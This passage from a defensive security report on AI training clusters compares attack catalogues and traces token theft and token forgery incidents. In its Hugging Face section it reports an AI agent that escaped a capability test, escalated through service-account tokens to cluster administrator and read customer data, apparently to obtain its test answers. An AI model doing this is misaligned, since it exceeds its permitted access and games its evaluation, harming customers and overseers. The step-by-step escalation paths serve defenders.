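Microsoft's matrix, by contrast, lists access to cloud resources from a pod as a single technique, while MITRE's divides it into several. The Center treated the step from a container to the cloud as a move from one ATT&CK platform to another. The Containers matrix covers theft of the token that makes this step possible, under Steal Application Access Token, and the IaaS matrix covers what the thief then does with storage or virtual machines.

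MITRE and Microsoft also describe ARP poisoning in different settings. In this attack, one machine on a local network poses as another by giving out false address information. MITRE's detection strategy for it covers Linux, Windows and macOS. Microsoft showed that it can also work between pods if they share a basic network bridge on their node, and that an attacker could use it to steal another pod's cloud identity. Whether a training cluster is vulnerable depends on its network plug-in.

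Only MITRE's matrix has separate entries for password guessing, building a malicious image directly on a node and disabling security tools. It also has one for Inhibit System Recovery, which includes deleting backups and earlier versions of stored objects. An attacker who wanted to ruin a training run would need to delete any older checkpoints the developer had kept.

### The Kubeflow mining attacks

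Kubeflow is an open-source toolkit for running machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes. In April 2020, Microsoft's security researchers noticed the same suspicious container image on many customers' clusters. The image contained XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. Most of the clusters ran Kubeflow, so the researchers inferred that the attackers had come in through it. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) reports that the attack affected tens of clusters and describes it as the first attack Microsoft had identified that specifically targeted Kubeflow.

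The weak point was the dashboard. By default, it accepts connections only from inside the cluster, and users reach it through a tunnel via the Kubernetes API server. Some users had given it a public internet address, probably because the tunnel was inconvenient. Anyone who found the address could use the dashboard as if they were a researcher.

From there an attacker could start a miner in at least two ways. Kubeflow lets users open a Jupyter notebook, an interactive page for running code, and choose its container image, so the attacker could choose an image that contained a miner. They could also run code in an ordinary notebook and use its service account, which by default had permission to deploy more containers in the same namespace (a named subdivision of the cluster).

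The Record's *Microsoft ML infrastructure under attack from cryptomining gangs again* (2021) reported that the attacks peaked in June 2020, died down after Microsoft's warning and returned in May 2021. Weizman (2021), in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, described the second wave. The attackers used their access to many dashboards to start machine-learning pipelines that mined cryptocurrency with TensorFlow. The miners started on the various clusters at the same time, and Weizman concluded that the attackers had scanned for targets beforehand and kept a list. Attackers may therefore already have found an exposed dashboard even if they have not yet used it.

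Both catalogues have an entry for each step:

| Step | Microsoft | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Open an exposed dashboard | Exposed sensitive interfaces | External Remote Services |
| Start a container | New container, backdoor container | Deploy Container |
| Use a notebook's service account to deploy more | Container service account | Application Access Token |
| Mine cryptocurrency | Resource hijacking | Compute Hijacking |

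The match in the first row comes from Microsoft's *Exposed sensitive interfaces*, and MITRE's description of Deploy Container mentions Kubeflow. But analysts don't all label the attack the same way. Wiz's *Misconfigured KubeFlow abuse* puts it under Initial Access but gives it the number of Container Administration Command, which MITRE lists only under Execution. A team that imports labels from several companies may therefore miscount how often attackers use a technique.

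The simplest protection is to keep the dashboard off the public internet and require a login. Microsoft also recommends allowing only trusted container images. That would have stopped the unusual image from 2020, but it may do little against a miner built on TensorFlow, because such clusters normally run TensorFlow.

### Why mining dominates the evidence

Mining also shaped the catalogues. Microsoft cited a mining campaign against Kubernetes as its example of how its knowledge of real attacks had helped the Center's project.

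One reason is that mining is probably common. It makes money on almost any computer, so attackers can automate it and run it on anyone's cluster. Machine-learning clusters are especially attractive because their nodes are powerful and often have GPUs.

Mining is also easier to notice than theft. A miner has to keep running to earn anything, and it uses computing power that somebody pays for. A security company that monitors thousands of clusters can spot the same program on dozens of them, as Microsoft did. A thief who wants one developer's model needs to copy it only once, and the training job carries on as before. The victim also has less reason to talk about the theft, since news of it could alarm customers and investors.

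The real rates of detection and publication are unknown, but an invented example shows how far this could distort the public record. Suppose attackers mine on 100 clusters and steal weights from 20. If victims notice half of the mining and publish a fifth of what they notice, there will be 10 public reports of mining. If they notice a tenth of the thefts and publish a tenth of those, the expected number of reports is 0.2. Mining would then be five times as common as theft but would produce fifty times as many reports.

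Some evidence comes from AI companies, which can see attackers' activity even if the targets never do. Anthropic used ATT&CK to classify how 832 accounts had used its AI models before it banned them for misuse, and found activity under all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. But Anthropic picked these accounts because it had enough detail to classify them, so the sample may leave out the most careful attackers.

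The mining cases are good evidence for the first half of an attack to steal weights. A thief could enter through the same dashboard, start a container and use the same service account. If the namespace also had storage volumes with checkpoints, the new container could attach them and read the files. The Containers matrix doesn't cover that last step. Microsoft's matrix has two techniques for collecting data but none for exfiltrating it, so the defender has to work out the rest from ATT&CK's other platforms or the cluster's design. Recording next to each step whether attackers have done it on a machine-learning cluster, have done it elsewhere, or could do it in theory helps keep a plausible chain of steps from looking better documented than it is.

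Detection rules written for cryptocurrency miners check for heavy processor use or connections to known mining services. Copying a checkpoint need not cause either, so these rules won't help much in detecting it. Heavy GPU use is also a poor warning sign on a training cluster, because the GPUs are supposed to be busy.

### Choosing between them

The argument for an evidence-based list is that security teams have limited time. They have to write and test each detection rule, then deal with its false alarms. One campaign through exposed dashboards hit tens of clusters, while CoreDNS poisoning had no known victims when MITRE considered it. A team that gives both the same attention is probably wasting effort. In *Containers Matrix* (datascience.ch), the Swiss Data Science Center advises concentrating on the most relevant techniques and not aiming for 100% coverage. Real attacks also give defenders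 something specific to test their rules against.

Waiting for evidence delays new entries. Microsoft listed backdoor containers in April 2020, including the use of a DaemonSet, a Kubernetes object that keeps a copy of a pod on every node. In December 2022 it still found no equivalent in MITRE's Containers matrix. MITRE has since added Container Service, which describes the same use of DaemonSets, but a defender who relied on the Containers matrix alone would have waited more than two and a half years for that entry. Waiting for evidence works reasonably well for mining, where attackers repeat themselves and later victims can learn from earlier ones, but badly for an AI developer that might be the first victim of a new kind of theft.

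The broader list is the better guide to configuration, because a team can often block a possible attack with one change to permissions. Restricting who may install webhooks or edit the CoreDNS settings takes little effort, so little is wasted if nobody ever tries those attacks. Detection rules take more work to maintain, so it makes sense to start with the techniques that attackers are known to use. On a training cluster, new or altered webhooks deserve an alert as well, because one malicious webhook could affect every later job, and legitimate changes should be rare enough for someone to check each one.

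## Workload identity: how a running job obtains cloud access

The attackers who entered clusters through Kubeflow could use a notebook's service account to start more containers. In a rented cluster, the same kind of account often gives access to the cloud too, because a training job has to read data from an object store and write checkpoints to it. A workload identity is the identity a running program uses to request such access.

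Unlike a researcher, a running job has to get cloud access without a person there to sign in. The older solution was for an administrator to create a secret key for a cloud account and store it in a file or setting that the job could read. The key worked from anywhere until someone revoked it, and people copied it into scripts, container images and code repositories. Workload identity federation removes the need to store a cloud key with the job. The job proves which service account it runs under, and the cloud returns credentials that expire, usually within hours.

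### How a token becomes cloud credentials

Cloud vendors developed this method as a practice, not a single standard, and Google Cloud introduced the term in 2021, according to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026). The exchange on a Kubernetes cluster goes as follows:

1. When a pod starts, its node asks the Kubernetes API server for a token for the pod's service account and puts it in a file inside the container. The token is a short signed text. It contains the issuer (the cluster), the subject (the service account and its namespace), the audience (the service that should accept the token) and an expiry time.
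2. The job sends this token to the cloud's security token service.
3. The token service fetches the cluster's public keys, unless it already has them, and checks the signature. An attacker who steals the matching signing key can forge tokens that pass this check.
4. The token service compares the issuer, subject and audience with a trust rule that a cloud administrator wrote in advance.
5. If everything matches, it returns temporary credentials for a cloud role, a named set of permissions. The job uses them to read or write the bucket.

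A token's audience limits which services accept it. A job may identify itself to an internal service with a token, and that service should not be able to use the same token to get the job's cloud credentials. But a token intended for the cloud is still a bearer token, so the cloud accepts it from anyone who holds it. The cloud can verify that Kubernetes issued the token to a certain service account, but it can't verify that the program presenting it is the one the researcher meant to run.

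### The Amazon, Google and Microsoft versions

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends the cloud providers' own workload identity systems over stored keys. Amazon has two, IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA) and the newer EKS Pod Identity. Both use the same idea, but the administrator writes the trust rule in a different place for each, so they fail in different ways.

| Version | Where the trust rule is | Who makes the exchange | A likely mistake |
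|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon IRSA | On the cloud role | The job's own software | A wildcard that matches too many service accounts |
| Amazon EKS Pod Identity | In a link between a service account and a role, kept with the cluster's settings | An agent on the node | Letting too many people edit the links |
| Google Workload Identity Federation for GKE | In the permissions on a resource or a cloud account | A metadata server on the node | Putting test and production clusters in one project |
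| Microsoft Entra Workload ID | On an application or managed identity in Entra | The job's own software | Attaching many service accounts to one powerful identity |

In Google's version of workload identity, all clusters in a Google Cloud project share one pool of identities, so a service account in a test cluster counts as the same identity as one with the same name and namespace in the production cluster. An administrator of the test cluster could create a service account with the matching name and namespace and get the production job's access. Keeping the clusters in separate projects prevents this.

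Slurm has no equivalent of Kubernetes service accounts, because its jobs run under the researcher's Linux user name. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, can give these jobs their own identities, since it also covers services outside Kubernetes. Without workload identities, researchers may keep cloud keys in their home directories, on shared storage that an attacker with root on one node can often read.

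### Tokens that don't expire

Until a 2022 release, Kubernetes created a permanent token for every service account and stored it as a secret in the cluster. Upgraded clusters can still contain these tokens, and administrators can still create them by hand. Anyone who can read secrets in the namespace can copy a token and use it until somebody deletes the secret.

Newer tokens expire, and the Kubernetes API server rejects them once their pod is gone. A cloud that checks only a token's signature and contents will still accept it until it expires. Some newer tokens can last a long time because Kubernetes, to avoid breaking old software, introduced a default setting that extended the lifetime of the tokens it mounts for its own API server to as much as a year. A defender should therefore check the expiry time in a real token before relying on it.

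### The node's metadata service

A cloud machine can get its settings and temporary credentials for its cloud role from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. A pod that can reach this address can also get the credentials of the node it runs on. These credentials often give broader access than any one job needs, because the node has to fetch images and set up networking for every pod it runs. If an engineer gave the node's role access to the checkpoint bucket as a shortcut, every pod that can reach the address has that access too.

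Cloud software libraries commonly try the metadata service when they find no other credentials. A job with a broken workload identity may therefore keep running with the node's permissions without anyone noticing.

Blocking pods from the metadata service is effective, but it can break cluster components that depend on it. In KubeFM's *We Broke Our EKS Cluster Autoscaler with the AL2023 Migration* (2026), the engineer Dilshan Wijesooriya describes a move to Amazon Linux 2023, which blocks this access by default. The autoscaler, which adds and removes nodes, had relied on the node's role and silently lost its permissions. Wijesooriya recommends moving such components to IRSA before changing the operating system, then removing the permissions that the node's role no longer needs. Even with the block in place, a pod that uses the node's network can usually still reach the service. Some training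 jobs run that way to use the fabric, so operators should test the block on a real training pod as well as a web server.

### How one pod leads to other identities

An attacker who runs code in a pod gains the permissions of the pod's service account, in both Kubernetes and the cloud, though these may be very limited. *The Container Was Not the Prize. The Token Was* (Wes, 2026) stresses that a stolen token does not necessarily give administrator access, and that its value depends on the permissions and network paths behind it.

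Someone who can create pods in a Kubernetes namespace can usually obtain the token of any service account in it. The person creating a pod chooses its service account, and Kubernetes normally checks only whether they may create pods in that namespace, not whether they may use that account. They can then read the account's token from inside the pod. Permission to create Kubernetes jobs has the same effect, since Kubernetes then creates the pods. Someone with permission to request tokens directly can get one without starting a pod.

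Training clusters run a lot of software that creates pods on behalf of others. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues installed operators, which are programs that manage other software in a cluster, for NVIDIA GPUs and for the distributed-computing system Ray. An operator that serves many namespaces may need to create pods in all of them, which makes its token unusually valuable to an attacker. *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) introduced a tool that checks operators for excessive permissions.

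ATT&CK covers most of this path, but under several techniques:

| What the attacker does | Closest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|
| Reads a pod's token | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) |
| Requests a new token for another service account | Steal Application Access Token (T1528), although nothing goes missing |
| Sends the token to the Kubernetes API server or the cloud's token service | Application Access Token (T1550.001) |
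| Starts a pod under another service account | Deploy Container (T1610) |
| Gets the node's credentials | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) |
| Uses the cloud role | Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) |

There is good evidence of token theft. MITRE ATT&CK's *Steal Application Access Token* (T1528) includes among its examples the group TeamPCP and Peirates, an open-source tool for testing Kubernetes security. But Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious Kubernetes pod token access* classifies a pod reading another pod's token as Credentials In Files (T1552.001), so a search for T1528 alone would miss that alert. ATT&CK has no separate entry for a badly written trust rule because it is a defender's mistake rather than an attacker's action.

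### A loose trust rule and a strict one

Suppose a company runs notebooks and training jobs on one cluster. The notebook pods run in the "research" namespace and use the "notebook" service account, which has a cloud role that can read a dataset bucket. The training jobs run in the "training" namespace and use the "trainer" service account, which has a cloud role that can read and overwrite checkpoints.

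An administrator could write the trust rule for the checkpoint role in two ways. A loose rule accepts a token from any service account in the cluster, which saves editing the rule whenever a new team arrives. A strict rule accepts only the account "trainer" in the namespace "training", with the cloud's token service as the audience. An intruder in a notebook pod could then reach the following:

| Target | Loose rule | Strict rule |
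|---|---|---|
| Dataset bucket | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints, with the notebook's own token | Yes | No |
| Checkpoints, by starting a pod as "trainer" | Yes, but unnecessary | Only if the notebook account can create pods in "training" |
| The node's cloud permissions | If the pod can reach the metadata service | If the pod can reach the metadata service |

Under the loose rule, the intruder only has to request the other role using the notebook's existing token, which the cloud accepts.

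The strict rule works because the two accounts are in separate namespaces. If they shared a namespace, an intruder who could create pods there could run a pod as "trainer" and satisfy the rule. The trust rule and the permission to create pods therefore need checking together, though different teams often manage them.

### What attackers have done with these identities

Sysdig, a cloud security company, found an early, well-documented case in a customer's environment and named it SCARLETEEL. *SCARLETEEL* (Pellitteri, 2023) describes how an intruder moved from a container running an internet-facing service into the customer's Amazon account and stole proprietary software. According to Wiz's summary, the intruder started a cryptocurrency miner, took temporary credentials for the cluster's cloud role, and used them to copy storage bucket data and the source code of small cloud programs.

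One bucket held a file from Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from written descriptions. According to The Stack, the file contained access keys in plain text. The intruder tried to use it to get into the company's other Amazon accounts. Sysdig said in a statement quoted by SC Media that the intruder read more than 1 TB in total. That is almost five times the size of INTELLECT-3's weights.

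Sysdig concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to steal software, not mine cryptocurrency. Dark Reading's *Pernicious Permissions* (2023) instead described an opportunistic mining attack that turned into targeted theft. If Dark Reading is right, a mining gang that gets into a training cluster might also steal the model once it discovers it. Responders should therefore check which credentials the miner's pod could reach as well as deleting the pod. Brucato's *SCARLETEEL 2.0* (2023) later reported that the attackers had adapted their tools to newer defences and added Amazon's Fargate container service to their targets.

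Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, investigated a break-in at a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 that shows how useful the ability to create a pod is to an attacker. The attackers tricked a developer with a targeted message, took over the developer's open cloud session and used it to start a pod in the production cluster. The pod exposed the token of a service account used for deploying software. That account's much broader permissions let them list secrets, plant a backdoor in a production pod and move into the exchange's cloud systems. They stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency without needing a flaw in Kubernetes. Unit 42 connects the attack to Slow Pisces, a North Korean state-sponsored group.

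Attackers have also automated the search for tokens. In December 2025, a flaw called React2Shell let them run code in many web applications. Unit 42 saw attacks on cloud services within days of the flaw's disclosure. Once inside a container, attackers collected its service account token and looked for cloud credentials in its settings and the metadata service. TeamPCP's malware checks whether it is running in Kubernetes and, if so, starts a program that collects credentials there.

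The most detailed case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's view that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test. The agent got in by abusing the system that processes uploaded datasets, which let it run code in a production pod.

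From there, the agent mostly used identities. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) give the main steps:

1. The agent got the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes, these also identify the node to the Kubernetes API server.
2. A node may request tokens for the pods it runs. The agent used this to get new tokens for service accounts belonging to storage drivers.
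3. It found a role that allowed pod creation anywhere in the cluster. It started a privileged pod with access to the node's files and became root on the node.
4. In the cluster's secrets, it found a credential that several internal clusters shared. Because of a setup error, this credential belonged to a group with unrestricted administrator rights.

tl;dr sec puts the time from foothold to administrator of several clusters at under 13 hours. The agent had earlier tried to reach the metadata service through the dataset loader, but a list of allowed addresses stopped it, according to Elastic. The list didn't restrict code already running in the pod. Hugging Face blocked pods from the metadata service across the cluster only afterwards.

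The damage was limited. The agent read an internal database and five customer datasets with solutions to security exercises, but network records rule out bulk copying from the database. Hugging Face found no changes to customers' models. On this evidence, the agent had enough access to do much more damage.

### How common the problem is

Unit 42 saw suspicious activity that might indicate theft of service account tokens in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. It also reports a 282% rise in Kubernetes alerts related to token theft, from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025. But 275,210 of the 2025 alerts came in December, when React2Shell appeared. Excluding December from both years, the rise was 70%.

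An alert doesn't confirm a theft, and one attack can trigger many alerts. The 50 customers with the most alerts accounted for 97.6% of the total. The figures are reasonable evidence that attackers look for these tokens, but they don't measure how many service accounts have excessive permissions or how many permanent tokens remain in use.

### Whether short-lived tokens are enough

Unit 42 recommends short-lived tokens tied to a pod. A thief who takes one token and leaves has little time to use it before it expires. Expiry also makes tokens in old backups useless, whereas a permanent key can still work years later.

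Token expiry doesn't stop an attacker who stays inside the job. A training run can last for weeks, so the node keeps replacing the token before it expires, and malicious code in the pod can read each new one. Even a single set of credentials may last long enough to copy a model's weights. Amazon's credentials for a service account last an hour by default, more than twice as long as it takes to copy a trillion-parameter model's weights over a 10-gigabit connection. Shortening the credentials' lifetime wouldn't help much, because the attacker can renew them just as the job does.

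An attacker with permission to request tokens can keep getting new ones. SecureLayer7 points out that alerts designed for stolen permanent secrets don't catch this. At Hugging Face, the agent needed no permanent key for its early moves, and trackr.live found that nearly every step after the break-in used valid credentials or existing permissions.

The role's permissions therefore matter more than how long its credentials last. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains that an administrator attaches Kubernetes permissions to a service account in advance, and that they don't depend on what the program is doing. Engineers can reduce the harm from a compromised package by giving each run access only to its own checkpoints, so that the package can't read every model the company has trained.

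*Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds some rules that are easy to apply. Each workload should have its own service account rather than the namespace's default, and pods that don't call the Kubernetes API server shouldn't get a token for it. Pods without that token can still access the cloud, because the providers' systems obtain the cloud token separately. A cloud role can also be set to reject requests from outside the cluster's network. This prevents an attacker from using stolen credentials outside that network, but not from inside the pod.

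### Detecting stolen workload identities

Attackers leave evidence on the node, in the Kubernetes audit log and in the cloud provider's log. Elastic advises combining all three, because each covers only part of the attack path.

| Signal | Where to look | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual program reads a token | Process and file monitoring on the node | In a notebook, the user and the intruder may both run Python |
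| A pod reads another pod's token | File monitoring on the node | Palo Alto Networks' alert needs 30 days of training data |
| Someone requests a new service account token | Kubernetes audit log | Nodes make such requests all the time |
| A new pod has high privileges or an unexpected service account | Kubernetes audit log | Operators create pods all day, some of them privileged |
| Someone uses a node's role from a new network | Cloud log | Use from inside the cluster looks normal |

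Unit 42 warns that some clusters run with the Kubernetes audit log switched off, which removes two of these signals. Even when the cloud log records the exchange of a token for credentials, it may not record which checkpoints the job then reads.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, December 2026) demonstrates a newer Amazon feature that copies details from an identity token into CloudTrail, Amazon's log of cloud requests. Steele used it to distinguish an engineer's actions from those of an AI agent on the engineer's laptop. A training cluster could use the same approach to record which job made a request, if its token issuer supplied that information. Requests from malicious code inside a legitimate job would still be logged under that job's name.

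Collecting more signals doesn't help unless someone connects them. Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the attack, much of which took place over a weekend, but the company's systems didn't raise the alerts' priority as they should have. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

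Wes suggests following the attack in order, from the code that ran in the pod to the token it read, the permissions it tested, and its actions in Kubernetes and then in the cloud. Elastic's *Service Account Token or Certificate Access Followed by Kubernetes API Request* recommends cutting off access by removing the service account's permissions and recreating the account, which invalidates its tokens in Kubernetes. This doesn't cancel credentials the cloud has already issued, so responders also have to revoke the cloud role's active sessions.

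## Forged tokens and abused federation

A cloud checks the signature on a training job's token before accepting it, and companies use the same check for their staff. An employee signs in once, and the code repository, mail system and cloud control plane then accept a signed token instead of another password. Engineers call this federation, which means one system accepts identities that another has verified. It is safe only while the issuer alone can sign tokens, because an attacker who steals the signing key can forge a token in anyone's name.

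### How forgery differs from theft

An attacker can steal a token issued to someone else, replay a captured token by presenting it again, or forge a token that the issuer never issued. An attacker can also add a new issuer or signing key to those the victim's systems trust, then sign tokens with their own key. These attacks can look alike in a file access log, but defenders have to stop them in different ways.

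| Attack | What ends it | Closest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Revoking the token or waiting for it to expire | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) |
| Replay | The same, or a service that refuses tokens it has already seen | Application Access Token (T1550.001) |
| Forgery | Replacing the signing key everywhere that accepts it | Forge Web Credentials (T1606) |
| Trust modification | Removing the added issuer or key | Trust Modification (T1484.002) |

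Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop token forgery because only the identity provider checks the second factor. After checking it and the password, the provider signs a token recording that the user has logged in. The application checks only this token, so a forger can skip the provider and never has to supply a second factor.

Resetting the user's password doesn't help either, because the application never checks it. Short token lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token but give little protection against a forged one, because the forger chooses the expiry date and can make another token at any time.

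### Golden SAML

*Golden SAML* (Reiner, November 2017) described how an intruder in a company's office network could get into its cloud accounts by forging signed login statements. Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) is a standard format for these statements. Many companies produced them with Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft software that they ran on their own servers, where the signing key was also stored. An intruder who took over the AD FS service account could export the key without being an administrator of the whole Windows network.

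From then on, the intruder could work from anywhere and pose as any user with any permissions. Some applications would even accept a user who didn't exist there. The one obstacle Reiner found was that Amazon's cloud rejected statements more than five minutes old, whatever their expiry date, but an attacker with the key can sign a new one.

Reiner stressed that Golden SAML does not exploit a flaw in SAML, AD FS or Amazon's cloud. There is therefore no patch for it. Reiner advised monitoring the AD FS account, restricting access to it and replacing the signing key regularly.

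### The SolarWinds intrusions

Intruders used the technique in a large espionage campaign that came to light in December 2020. They had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds, and thousands of organisations installed the updates. According to Binary Defense, the attackers then chose high-value targets among those organisations. Many fewer organisations would therefore have faced forged tokens than received the code.

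Microsoft explained that the intruders at those targets used administrator rights on the victim's own network to get access to the SAML signing certificate, which let them impersonate any user, including highly privileged ones. Where they didn't steal the key, they could change the federation settings so that the cloud accepted tokens they issued. They used their access to read email and other files in the cloud. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* records that the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

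The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) that attackers were abusing the trust between office login systems and the cloud. It dated SAML forgery to at least 2017 (quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*) and thought many kinds of attackers, not only governments, could be using it. An AI developer can lose control of its GPUs through an old login server in the office, even if its cloud account is well defended.

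### Storm-0558

Moving the login server to a cloud provider protects the company's own key from office intruders but makes the company depend on the provider's keys. In May 2023, Storm-0558, an espionage group that Microsoft and others connect to China, began using forged tokens to read mailboxes in Microsoft's Exchange Online. The group got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

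The signing key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But its staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and that year they stopped replacing them altogether after a replacement contributed to a large cloud outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a stolen key that should have worked only for consumer mail also gave access to government mailboxes. In September 2018, the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise public keys at one shared address. Its software library for checking tokens verified that a signature matched a published key, but not that the key was valid for that type of account. In 2022, developers switched the mail system to the shared address, wrongly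 assuming that the library made both checks. Before that switch, the stolen key would probably not have worked on enterprise mail.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that compared the applications opening each mailbox with the usual ones. On 16 June 2023 the rule raised several alerts. It relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft supplied at the time only with a more expensive licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence, and Microsoft could not give them the records later because it had never collected them.

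Microsoft took ten days to realise that the tokens were forgeries. Investigators first suspected stolen credentials or infected devices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices on that theory. The key was so old that no legitimate system still signed with it, so every signature made with it came from the intruders. After revoking the key, Microsoft could search its logs for those signatures.

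The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on controls that other large cloud providers had and Microsoft lacked. Any of several ordinary measures, such as replacing keys on schedule, would have prevented the attack or made it much smaller.

### What nobody knows about the stolen key

Microsoft published an explanation of the theft in September 2023. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and a software error had left the key in the crash dump, a copy of the program's memory. Staff had moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account. The company admitted that it no longer had logs showing the theft but called this the most probable route.

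Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The correction kept a weaker version of the theory, in which operational errors let the key leave the signing system and the intruders then found it through the engineer's account.

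Storm-0558 compromised the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. In 2021 the group captured the engineer's token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network, where it looked for material on identity systems. Microsoft knows of no other intrusion by the group into its network, but it has no direct evidence connecting this one to the stolen signing key.

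When the Board finished its review, Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the key was stolen. No one could rule out that the group had taken other keys. A company that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't be sure that it has prevented another theft by the same route. The Board recommends that providers log all access to signing keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires.

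### Forgery without a stolen key

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to impersonate anyone in almost any organisation that used Microsoft's Entra ID, without stealing a signing key. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes the "actor tokens" that Microsoft's services used to act on behalf of users. A service put a signed actor token inside a second, unsigned token that named the user. The Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing Entra ID, failed to check that the actor token came from the same organisation as the user. An attacker could therefore obtain a genuine actor token in their own account and name another organisation's administrator in the unsigned token.

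Entra ID did not log when it issued actor tokens, and nobody could revoke them during their 24-hour life. The tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the rules customers use to restrict logins by device or location. Reading data through the old interface left no record for the victim, although changing it usually did.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix three days later. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft found no sign in its telemetry that anyone had abused it. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had survived the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme Microsoft began after Storm-0558. Better key storage would not have helped, because every signature was genuine.

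Researchers at the security company Semperis have also described Silver SAML, a forgery that, according to Vulners, can work even where a company has defended itself against Golden SAML. It targets applications that accept logins from Entra ID. The risk arises when administrators create a signing key elsewhere and upload it to Entra ID, because a copy may remain on a laptop or in a file share. Letting Entra ID generate the key avoids this.

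The break-in at Hugging Face shows why responders need to distinguish these attacks. The Kubernetes API server issued the agent's new tokens, so a search for forged ones would have found nothing. Replacing the signing key would not have removed the permissions that let the agent request more tokens.

### The signing keys behind a training cluster

Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft, recommend that organisations keep an inventory of their keys, with the purpose, location and expected lifetime of each. For a training cluster on Kubernetes it would include at least these:

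| Signing key | Whom a thief could pose as | Who holds it | How it is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company identity provider, self-run | Any employee, including administrators | The company | By its staff, or automatically in some products |
| Company identity provider, hosted | Any employee, and perhaps other customers' staff | The vendor | By the vendor, except for some certificates that customers manage |
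| Kubernetes service account issuer | Any job or other service account in the cluster | The company, or the cloud provider on a managed service | By whoever holds it, often by hand on self-run clusters |
| Kubernetes certificate authority | Any user or node, including administrators | The same | Rarely, since it often lasts ten years |
| Cloud provider's own token keys | Possibly any customer's jobs and administrators | The cloud provider | By the provider, out of customers' sight |

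Slurm clusters commonly have one more, the MUNGE key, with which nodes vouch for users.

The company identity provider usually has the widest reach, because the same administrators use it to sign in to both the cloud control plane and the cluster. Replacing its signing keys regularly is not always easy. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared the NIST draft with Keycloak, a popular open-source identity provider, and found that automatic replacement of signing keys was still a request in Keycloak's backlog.

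An attacker with the Kubernetes issuer's key could forge a token for the "trainer" service account and exchange it for the cloud role that reads checkpoints. Even the strict trust rule would not stop this, because the attacker would write the names it requires into the token. Operators should give each cluster its own issuer key, so that a key stolen from a test cluster cannot be used to forge tokens for the cluster that trains models.

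The certificate authority's key is easy to forget because it signs certificates, not tokens. Kubernetes accepts these certificates as proof of identity, so anyone who has the key can make one for an administrator. Kubernetes can't revoke individual certificates, so responders have to replace the authority. On a cluster that the company runs itself, this key and the token-signing key are normally files on the machines that run the Kubernetes API server, and backups of those machines contain them too.

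Customers can't protect the cloud provider's keys, but they can ask how the provider limits the harm from losing one. The Board found considerable differences among providers. Google records as many tokens as it can in a database when it issues them, and checks the database when someone uses one. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. Amazon gives each user or role its own secret. Software derives a narrow key from that secret to sign each request, so a captured request authorises only that one action. This does not protect a customer whose job leaks the secret itself, as happens when an intruder copies temporary credentials out of a pod.

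Defending against trust modification requires a separate inventory of every issuer that the company's cloud accounts accept. An attacker who adds an issuer needs none of the keys above, but adding one is an administrative change that the cloud control plane normally logs. Legitimate changes of this kind are rare, so this is the easiest of the four attacks to detect.

### Matching each token to a record of its issue

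The issuer has no record of issuing a forged token, so a defender can in principle find forgeries by checking every token that a service accepted against the issuer's log. Google's database makes this check before granting access. Most other systems use stateless tokens, which the receiving service validates without contacting the issuer, so defenders have to compare logs afterwards.

Whether a customer can do this depends on who has the two records:

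| Token | Record of issue | Record of use | Can the customer match them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAML login from the company's own server to the cloud | Login server's log | Cloud log | Yes, if it keeps both |
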